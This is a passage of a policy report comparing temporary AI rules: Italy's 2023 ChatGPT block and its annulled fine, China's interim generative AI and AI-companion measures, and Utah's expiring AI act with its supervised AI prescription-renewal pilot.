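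Lifting the order so quickly therefore left much of the original dispute unresolved. ChatGPT could still make false statements about people. OpenAI had named a legal basis for training, but the authority had not yet examined whether it was valid. The conditions for lifting the order were easy to verify because they concerned notices and forms. A condition about how often ChatGPT was wrong would have addressed one of the authority's objections more directly, but it would have been much harder to verify in a month.

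OpenAI also had strong reasons to return. According to the authority, ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023. Regulators in France, Spain and Germany announced their own investigations in April, so a long dispute in Italy might have encouraged them to impose similar orders. The 30 April deadline was probably another reason, but OpenAI had asked for a meeting and an end to the block before there was any deadline.

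A later case suggests that the company's attitude matters most. In early 2025 the authority restricted two Chinese companies from processing Italian users' data through DeepSeek, a chatbot that had recorded millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. OpenAI had also disputed some of the authority's claims, but it had negotiated from the first week. No similarly quick settlement followed with DeepSeek, most likely because the companies rejected the authority's jurisdiction, and with it the authority's right to set conditions for lifting the restriction.

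The two cases differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a company's attitude. DeepSeek had released its models for anyone to download, so other firms could offer them in Italy without sending users' data to DeepSeek. The order therefore hindered the spread of DeepSeek's technology less than the 2023 order had hindered the spread of ChatGPT.

### Programmers and the block

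The block gave economists a natural experiment, because people in Italy suddenly lost a tool that people in neighbouring countries kept. Borwankar and colleagues used it to check their findings about Stack Overflow's ban. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University studied programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and reached quite different conclusions in two versions of their study.

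The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) appeared while the block was still in force. It compared over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. Output here meant software releases by people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Their chance of releasing something on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. Their total activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by people without an affiliation. The fall in releases had disappeared by the third working day.

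Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the earlier paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a study of more than 36,000 users. They added Spain to the comparison, used broader measures of output, and compared four working days before the block with four working days after it began. This time they found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced users, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became more productive. Their chance of recording any output on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users' output hardly changed, although they resolved slightly fewer of the bugs and other tasks listed on projects.

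Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, and cite an analysis of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. They concede that the chatbot may instead have been a distraction. The result covers only a few days and the models of early 2023, but it undermines the claim that the Italian order halved programmers' output.

One reason for the small effect is that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology. Many people could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Google measures the share of searches on a topic relative to that topic's peak. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that this measure for VPN searches in Italy rose by 52 points on the first working day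 of the block and by an average of about 21 points over that week. The number of people using hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%.

These figures show that people looked for ways around the block, but not how many succeeded. People who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and Tor users may have had other reasons. Many employers also forbid such tools on work computers. The authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing data but had not forbidden anyone to use ChatGPT. OpenAI complied by blocking Italian internet addresses, although some users got around the block.

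### Share prices and financial analysts

Investors seem to have reacted more strongly than programmers. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in Europe. They classed firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to ChatGPT, because it could do or help with many of their employees' tasks. During the block, shares in exposed Italian firms performed 8.7% worse than those in the matched firms, after allowing for differences between less exposed firms in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Smaller and younger firms also did worse than larger and older ones. The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly.

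Much of the 8.7% gap came from gains abroad. In the same calculation, exposed firms elsewhere in Europe outperformed less exposed ones by 4.7%, while in Italy exposed firms underperformed by about 4%. The exposed Italian firms may have missed out on a rise in AI-related shares. Bertomeu and colleagues found similar results when they used only British firms for comparison, which makes it less likely that fear of bans elsewhere in the EU distorted the estimate. They also found no similar fall in exposed firms after earlier bad news for Italy, the worsening of its credit outlook in August 2022.

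But the loss of ChatGPT for four weeks cannot explain such a large estimate. Few firms could have depended on a four-month-old chatbot for almost a tenth of their value, and the exposed firms' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after the service returned. The researchers suggest that investors still feared further regulation. If so, the share prices reflect what investors expected from Italian regulators over several years, and a temporary order can impose costs that outlast it. Something else may instead have depressed these shares. The calculation gives large companies more weight, so news about a few of them could have affected the result.

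The evidence on financial analysts is more direct, because it compares analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same Italian firm. In the 2023 version, Bertomeu and colleagues found that the analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely than the foreign analysts to issue a forecast in a given month. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, then used software that detects AI text to show that Italian analysts relied less on AI during the block. The fall was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI text. Stack Exchange had found such detectors too inaccurate for judging single posts, but they are more useful for comparing groups, provided they make similar errors in each. The block seems to have reduced AI use, at least among people who work in offices.

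### The fine and its annulment

The authority continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In January 2024 it formally accused OpenAI of breaching the GDPR, and on 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million, about 1.58% of its worldwide revenue for 2023. The fine had three parts:

- €9 million for failing to show a legal basis for training, inform people properly and check ages;
- €5.68 million for failing to run the information campaign as ordered;
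- €320,000 for not reporting the fault of 20 March to the Italian authority.

The incident that started the case therefore accounted for about 2% of the fine, and the authority rated that breach as minor. The campaign accounted for almost 38%. The authority also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

OpenAI appealed. In March 2025, the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator, which leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act on its own territory. But on 15 February 2024, the Irish regulator formally recognised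 OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base.

The GDPR does not say what should happen if a company acquires a base in the middle of a case. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), relies on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, the body through which national regulators coordinate, that a pending case should move to the new lead regulator. The Italian authority argued that this applied only to continuing breaches, which it had passed to Ireland, and that it could still punish breaches that had ended earlier. It cited the board's description of the problem as concerning "mainly" continuing breaches. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the authority should have handed over the entire case because it had not reached a final decision by February 2024.

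Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga (2026) reject this reasoning in *Establish, Then Escape?*, arguing that it leaves a gap in enforcement when a company launches a new service. A company could breach the rules, then set up an EU base and take the case away from the regulator that started it. The lead regulator could still pursue the breaches, but the company would gain time and have a different regulator judge its conduct. On the court's reading, the Italian authority could have avoided the problem by moving faster. It had issued the emergency order more than ten months before Ireland took over, but it notified OpenAI of the formal charges only 20 days before.

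The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land reports that the court did not rule on the company's other arguments because its ruling on jurisdiction settled the case. The annulment is therefore not evidence that the 2023 objections were wrong. It also does not undermine the authority's jurisdiction to issue the emergency order, because the court accepted that the authority had lawfully opened its formal proceedings in January 2024, before Ireland took over.

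### Whether the temporary order achieved more

Within four weeks, the emergency order led OpenAI to explain its use of personal data, offer ways to object and ask users their age. The final decision took another year and a half. The Court of Rome then annulled it, so it produced neither a fine nor a campaign. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) concludes that the authority's procedural defeat was in practice as bad as losing on the merits.

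OpenAI might have made some of the changes without the order. It had drafted an assessment of its data use in February 2023 and updated its privacy policy on 14 March. Age checks are the change most likely due to the authority, because OpenAI agreed to consider them only after the authority demanded them. The company maintained that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required them.

The order also worked best where OpenAI had to act before ChatGPT could return. OpenAI met the first seven conditions within 17 days, though loosely in places. The age verification plan and the campaign were due after ChatGPT was back, and each led to months of correspondence. The authority had only suspended the order and had reserved the right to intervene again, but it did not block ChatGPT a second time over the campaign. It fined OpenAI instead, but the fine did not survive in court. Making the campaign a condition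 of return would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to agree on its content, though it would have kept Italian users waiting longer.

Critics objected to how the authority had acted. The president did not explain in the order why he could not wait for the board to meet. OpenAI had fixed the fault ten days earlier, on the day it discovered it, and the authority's other objections concerned practices that had been going on for months. The authority also restricted the service before asking the company how ChatGPT worked. The board's confirmation and the meeting with OpenAI came within nine days, which limited the harm from a mistaken decision, but the company had to withdraw the service before it got a hearing. A short notice period would have allowed an earlier hearing with little harm, unless the authority believed that a few more days of data collection would do serious damage.

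Another objection was that Italy had acted alone. Matteo Salvini, then deputy prime minister, complained that Italian companies and young people would fall behind those in other European countries. His claim has some support from the results for financial analysts but little from those for programmers. However, people elsewhere also benefited, because OpenAI offered its objection form to users across Europe when the authority had required it only for people in Italy.

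Italy could not easily repeat the order against OpenAI now that the company has a recognised base in Ireland. The GDPR still lets regulators in other countries take urgent measures on their own territory, but only for up to three months. Such a measure would therefore have an end date, whereas the 2023 order had none once the board had confirmed it.

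## China's interim measures for generative AI

Chinese regulators issued an interim measure for generative AI in July 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT returned to Italy. Unlike the Italian order, it has no exit condition. It also has no end date and was still in force in its original form in November 2026.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting and issued the measures with six other government bodies, including the ministries for science, industry and policing. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes them as the first legally binding rules in the world written specifically for generative AI. An official explanation,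 republished by the Fushun government as *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, says the technology has created economic opportunities but also problems with false information, personal data, data security and bias.

The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, label AI-made images and video, handle complaints and keep minors from becoming too dependent on the service. They must also prevent illegal output, including pornography, false information and incitement against the state or the socialist system. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the regulator. The measures do not define which services those are.

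The measures also treat the provider as the producer of whatever its model generates. Chinese law had usually held platforms liable for other people's content only if they knew, or should have known, that it was infringing. According to Zou and Zhang, the 2023 measures were the first Chinese rules to give an AI provider the duties of a content producer, on top of a platform's duty to stop illegal content from spreading.

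### The April 2023 draft

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final text followed on 13 July, three months after the draft, whereas a law passed by the national legislature can take several years. Cai (2023) sets the two versions side by side in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, and the final one is much milder.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
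| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain the model or take similar steps within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it, correct the problem by retraining or other means, and report it; no deadline |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Every service, before it opens to the public | Only services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
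| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | None beyond those in other laws |

No language model could have met the draft's accuracy standard, because all of them sometimes produce false statements. Every provider would have been in breach from the first day, and officials would have had to choose whom to punish. The three-month deadline had a similar flaw, since retraining a model does not guarantee that it will never produce the same content again. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) describes the change as a move from prescribed outcomes to a standard for the process. That made compliance possible but harder to judge, because officials have to decide whether a company's measures were "effective" instead of just checking whether three months have passed.

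The final text also exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Zou and Zhang attribute the narrower scope and lighter duties to comments on the draft. They also describe a wider concern about China's competitiveness. The legal scholar Liming Wang, for example, argued that falling behind in technology was a greater danger to China than the other risks of AI.

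### What "interim" means

Regulators added the word "interim" to the title in the final version, which also had softer duties than the draft. According to Zou and Zhang, Chinese lawmakers often use interim measures to test an approach before they consider a higher-level law, and the word implies that the rule is likely to be temporary.

Although the measures are called interim, the last of their 24 articles gives a start date but no end date, and there is no review clause. They therefore stay in force by default. The closest thing to a plan for revision is Article 16, which requires ministries to write rules or guidelines for different types of service and levels of risk but sets no deadline.

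China has not enacted the higher-level law either. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023, and the national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. But Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a 2026 overview, reports that no official draft has appeared. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article that commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening oversight, but it gives companies no detailed duties.

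A more concrete change may come through the general regulation on internet services, which ranks above the ministries' own measures. In July 2026 the CAC published a revised draft of the regulation for a second round of comments. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) describes a new section on AI that covers labelling and serious safety risks and bars companies from forcing AI services on users. Yicai's summary does not mention repealing the 2023 measures. The CAC still cited those measures as the basis for its filing system on 20 November 2026, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

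### A new rule for each new use

Regulators have added narrower rules around the 2023 text rather than rewriting it, which Legal 500 calls a "small-incision" approach. The approach began before ChatGPT, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, followed in January 2023, and measures on labelling AI content followed in September 2025.

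Rulemaking sped up in 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists four documents from a few weeks in the spring: "trial" measures on ethics review, interim measures on AI companions, a draft on digital humans, and a set of standards for humanoid robots. In May three agencies added a policy document on AI agents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China explained in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026). The 2023 measures had focused on content, algorithms and data, and offered little guidance on agents or companions, according to Zhao's *China's new AI rules*.

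This approach lets regulators respond to a new product without reopening an agreement among seven government bodies, but the resulting rules overlap. The deep synthesis rules and the 2023 measures both cover AI-generated images and video, and when Zou and Zhang wrote, officials had not explained how the two relate. The provider of an AI companion now has to comply with both, as well as the rules on algorithms and companions.

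### The 2026 measures on AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend, partner or relative. The CAC published draft interim measures for them on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. It issued the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the authorities had identified emotional dependence, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users as risks that existing rules did not fully address.

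The draft measures in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) applied to any public AI service that imitated a human personality and interacted with people emotionally, which could have included most friendly chatbots. The final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), translated into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa, covers only services whose emotional interaction is continuous. It exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, provided that they do not involve such interaction. It is still hard to say whether the measures cover a general assistant that a lonely user confides in every night.

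The regulators relaxed some of the other duties and tightened others:

- The draft required a human to take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide or self-harm. The final version requires the provider to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but not to put a person in the chat.
- The draft allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent. The final version bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18, and requires a guardian's consent for other companion services for children under 14.
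- The draft forbade services that imitate an elderly user's relatives. The final version dropped this ban.
- The draft had no fines of its own. The final version allows fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan where someone's life or health has suffered.

The lower range of fines matches the one regulators deleted from the generative AI measures in 2023. Even the maximum is small for a large technology company, which would have more to fear from an order to stop the service.

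A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a companion service or adds companion features. It must also do so once the service has 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Major technical changes and risks to national security or the public interest require an assessment too, and officials at provincial level or above can demand one at any time. The user thresholds are the same in the draft and the final version.

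Because every launch already requires an assessment, the thresholds matter most for services that were small when they started or that opened before July 2026. A user count avoids the problem Dickinson and Frazier found with computing-power thresholds and is closer to the number of people at risk, but it doesn't measure how vulnerable they are. Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that regulators should consider users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection. They also find the definitions imprecise and would separate the duties of direct and indirect providers.

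The assessment must cover how long people use the service, how old they are, how the provider recognises and handles crises, and what users complain about. Provincial officials must review the reports every year and can inspect a company on site. This is a better source of evidence than anything in the 2023 measures, but officials only have to use it to check providers. They don't have to publish the results or examine whether, for example, the compulsory reminder after every two hours of use reduces dependence. The last article again gives only a start date.

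Some companies reacted before the measures took effect. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026) reported on 7 July that the largest Chinese developers had begun to switch off AI characters. If a company withdraws a product instead of adapting it, regulators learn little about whether their safeguards work. Xin Yanyan, of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, views the measures favourably in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). But she says developers still need to turn the principles into product design, and how far a provider may intervene in a user's life will have to be worked out in practice.

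### Standards, filings and campaigns

Much of what Chinese AI companies have to do in practice comes from documents and procedures that rank below the measures. In February 2024 TC260, a national standards committee, issued *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求*, which sets basic requirements for training data, models, safety measures and security assessments. Providers follow it when they assess their services, and officials use it as a reference when they judge the results. The committee can therefore change what a company must do to satisfy the regulator without any change to the wording of the 2023 measures.

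The labelling rules began as voluntary guidelines on marking AI content, which the committee published on 25 August 2023, ten days after the measures took effect. Zou and Zhang explain that such guidelines let regulators see how companies adopt a method before making it compulsory. In September 2024 the CAC published a draft regulation and a draft mandatory standard based on the guidelines, and both took effect in September 2025. Providers must now add visible labels to AI content and hidden markers to the file's metadata, and platforms that distribute the content must check for those markers.

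The 2023 measures refer only to security assessments and the filing of algorithms, but in practice the CAC now keeps a separate list of generative AI services. Apps that call a model already on the list follow a lighter procedure. They register with a local office and must display the model's name and number. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) give the official figures for the summer, and the CAC's November notice adds those for the autumn.

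| Period in 2026 | New filings | New registrations | Total filed | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

New filings rose slightly, while new registrations more than tripled. Registration, the lighter procedure, accounted for 36% of new entries in May and June and 63% in September and October. Regulators therefore adjusted the system, without amending the measures, to a market in which many companies build on other companies' models. The November notice does not give how many applications officials rejected or why. Only one of the 133 services filed in September and October was a companion service, but other companion services may run on models already on the list.

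Enforcement often takes the form of campaigns. In April 2026 the CAC began one against services that had skipped filing, failed to label content or spread false information, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints. By 2 September, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), officials had removed 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Local authorities in Beijing told platforms to improve their detection of banned material, while those in Shanghai pushed them to audit themselves. The measures are clearly being enforced, but without an estimate of how much harmful content remained, these counts of official actions are weak evidence of whether the rules work.

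### Fast learning or wide discretion

On one reading of this record, Chinese regulators learn quickly by taking small steps. Zou and Zhang, borrowing a term from the researcher Matt Sheehan, describe an "iterative" model in which officials keep issuing, updating and replacing rules as problems appear. Companies, academics and journalists take part in the debate, and the changes to both drafts suggest that regulators listen to at least some of them. The labelling rules fit this account best, because officials tried a voluntary method for two years before making it binding. A single AI law passed in 2023 would probably have included little about companions or agents, and the legislature might have needed years to amend it.

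The other reading is that "interim" mainly gives officials flexibility. Zou and Zhang, who are broadly sympathetic to the measures, concede that many clauses, including the one on accuracy and reliability, are too general to apply without further guidance. They also point out that the measures state no right of appeal for users whom a provider cuts off for allegedly generating illegal content. Officials decide which services can influence public opinion and which of the providers' measures are effective, and they can tighten or relax these judgements without announcing a change in the rules. The interim measures do not oblige officials to publish evidence or reconsider the rules.

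The two readings are compatible because they mostly concern different parts of the system. Regulators have responded quickly to new products. There is much less evidence that they have re-examined the duties they imposed in 2023, such as treating the provider as the producer of everything its model generates. They have added to those duties and worked out the details, but the original text looks like a sticky rule. Officials may have re-examined it in private, since they hold assessments from many services. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a private review from what McCray and colleagues called "changing without learning".

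An expiry date on the 2023 measures would not necessarily have left a gap, because other rules would still apply to AI companies. These include China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and its rules on algorithms and deep synthesis. Regulators could also make the existing system easier to judge without a sunset clause, by publishing what they learn from it. The first full year of the companion measures ends in July 2027. By then provincial offices should have data on how long people talk to companion services and how often providers intervene in a crisis. If regulators published a summary, outsiders could check whether the safeguards are helping.

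## Utah's expiring AI law and its supervised pilots

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, unlike China's interim measures, has an end date. The state legislature passed it in March 2024 as Senate Bill 149. It took effect on 1 May 2024, and much of it was due to expire a year later. Legislators have since moved the end date to 1 July 2027. Until then, Utah can run pilots in which companies use AI in ways that state law would otherwise forbid. In the best-known pilot, an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions.

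### The 2024 act

Half of the Utah State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) was temporary. The permanent half dealt with consumer protection. A company accused of misleading a customer could not defend itself by blaming generative AI. Anyone who used generative AI to deal with consumers had to disclose it if asked. People in licensed occupations regulated by the state's Department of Commerce had to disclose it without being asked, at the start of a conversation or before a written exchange. The state could fine violators up to $2,500 per violation.

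The temporary half of the law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the same department, along with a "learning laboratory" for the office to run. The office chooses areas of AI to study and can relax rules for companies that take part. Every year before 30 November, it must report its findings to a legislative committee and recommend new laws.

The sunset clause covered the office and the laboratory but not the disclosure duty. If legislators had failed to act, the duty would have stayed in force, while companies would have lost the chance to get an exemption and the state would have lost the body set up to learn from those exemptions.

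### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The law's first end date came too early for the laboratory to show much. Agreements with companies could last 12 months, so even a full-length pilot that began on the first day would have finished just as the law expired. Legislators therefore had to decide whether to keep the laboratory before it could complete one.

They extended it in two bills in the 2025 session. The Utah State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), or SB 332, only changes the date. SB 226 makes the same change among others. Both bills would normally have taken effect on 7 May 2025, six days after the office was due to close, so they included a clause that brought the extension into force as soon as the governor approved it, provided that two-thirds of each house had voted for it.

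SB 226, the Utah State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), also narrowed the disclosure duty. Companies now have to tell customers they are talking to an AI only if the customer clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are talking to a human. Professionals in occupations regulated by the Department of Commerce have to volunteer the information only in "high-risk" interactions. These include collecting health, financial or biometric data and giving medical, legal, financial or mental health advice that people could rely on for important decisions. A company is safe from enforcement if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout it. A doctor or therapist who uses a chatbot to advise patients still has to tell them, though the law firm Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*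 (2025) treats the change as a retreat.

Neither bill cites a finding from the laboratory. Of the 2025 bills covered in the National Law Review's *Understanding the Utah AI Act and Newly Effective Amendments* (2025), HB 452 has the clearest connection to the laboratory's work. It regulates mental health chatbots, and the office had made mental health its first subject of study. Among other things, the bill bars suppliers from selling users' identifiable health information. The laboratory was meant to work roughly this way, with study leading to legislation, although the office's study relied more on consultation and research than on results from a finished pilot.

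HB 320, the Utah State Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), rewrote the rules for the laboratory and took effect on 6 May. The table compares the three stages.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2025 bills | HB 320 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date of the office and laboratory | 1 May 2025 | 1 July 2027 | No change |
| Disclosure by licensed professionals | Always | In high-risk interactions | No change |
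| Longest possible agreement | 12 months plus one extension of 12 months | No change | 12 months plus two extensions of 12 months |
| Audits of companies | Optional cybersecurity audits for riskier systems | No change | Regular audits by the office |
| Immediate reports of harm to consumers | Required by the act | No change | Left to each agreement |

HB 320 strengthened supervision in one respect and weakened it in others. The office must now audit companies regularly, which reduces its dependence on their own reports. But the bill repealed the section that required companies to immediately report harm, privacy breaches and misuse of data. It also deleted the requirement that the office set benchmarks with each company and assess the outcome. The office can still put both requirements into an agreement.

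HB 320 also created "joint interpretation agreements", in which the office and another public body explain how an existing law applies to a company's AI. These suit a company that only needs to know whether its product is legal and isn't asking for an exemption.

### How a company gets an exemption

Utah calls its exemptions regulatory mitigation agreements. The current procedure, in Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) as amended, has five steps:

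1. **Application.** The company has to show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that consumers could benefit substantially, that it can monitor the risks, and that the test is suitably limited. As of January 2025, the Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* rules also required an application form, an application fee and an annual fee.
2. **Negotiation.** The company, the office and the agency that normally enforces the rules agree on who may use the product, which safeguards apply and which rules the state will relax. All other laws continue to apply.
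3. **Operation.** The agreement lasts for up to 12 months. The company sends the office the reports that the agreement requires, and the office audits how it uses the AI.
4. **Extension.** The company can ask for another 12 months, at least 30 days before time runs out. The office may agree twice.
5. **End.** The exemption expires, or the office cancels it earlier. It can do so at any time and for any reason.

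At expiry, the ordinary rules therefore apply again by default. A company that has performed well for three years still has to stop unless the legislature has changed the law by then. This gives it a reason to produce evidence that would persuade legislators, but also to make that evidence look good. The law does not specify what results would justify an extension or a cancellation.

### The Doctronic pilot

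Doctronic's contract with the state is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the 2024 act, argued that the programme would help patients get medicines, reduce costs and build trust.

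The contract lets the AI authorise a pharmacist to supply another 30, 60 or 90 days of a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. Utah's professional licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules on unlicensed practice and telehealth against Doctronic. It also agreed not to discipline doctors merely because their name is on a renewal by the AI, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. The contract does not stop an injured patient from suing.

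Federal law also does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and Utah cannot waive it, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot can run because the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

A renewal starts with an identity check. The patient then photographs the old prescription label or pill bottle, and Doctronic looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds one with a different dose, the case goes to a human clinician. Otherwise, the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back for a doctor to check.

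The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can renew more than 170 other medicines, including vitamin D, aspirin, antidepressants, a drug for irregular heartbeat and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Renewing vitamin D by mistake would rarely matter, but a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding if the patient's health has changed.

Doctors check fewer of the AI's decisions as the pilot proceeds:

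| Phase | Patients | What doctors check | New measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription | AI approval rate, agreement with doctors, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Requests by patients and pharmacists for a doctor |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

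Doctronic must send the state monthly figures on approvals, refusals and doctors' agreement with each, along with complaints and any harm it learns of. It must also submit a final report within 30 days of the contract's end.

The contract names these benchmarks but does not set the level of agreement that would let the pilot move to phase 2, or the number of errors that would stop it. The state has said that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before moving to phase 2. Without a number, the office has to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results, when it may be tempted to accept whatever level the AI has reached.

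The patient numbers also limit what the early phases can detect. If doctors check one decision for each of the first 250 patients and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If the AI made a serious error once in 500 decisions, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in phase 1. By the end of phase 2, after 1,250 decisions, that chance would fall to about 8%. Phase 2 is therefore the more informative safety test, but in that phase patients may take the medicine before a doctor notices a mistake.

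In Phase 3, doctors would catch few errors of this kind. If the AI handled 10,000 renewals a month with the same error rate, it would make about 20 serious errors, and doctors checking 5% of renewals would see one of them on average. The sample could reveal that the system was getting much worse, but patients and pharmacists would have to notice most of the individual mistakes.

### Early results

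About three months after launch, Utah updated its page on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state had received two monthly reports and no report of a serious safety incident. Where the AI and doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as none, minor, or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office concluded that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances.

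In May, the state published figures for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and, as TechTarget reported, passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals, and doctors disagreed with six or seven of them. In phase 3, most such renewals would reach the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them first.

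The six or seven disagreements in every 100 cases would not necessarily have led to harm. A doctor might, for example, want a recent blood test before renewing a drug that would almost certainly have been safe anyway. The severity of the disagreements matters more than their number, and the severity ratings in the state's update are reassuring. But the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, since doctors who see a recommendation before they decide may be inclined to accept it. The office has started an independent review.

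Doctronic's earlier evidence has similar limits. Its proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz were among the study's authors. The study also tested urgent care, which involves a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether an old treatment is still right.

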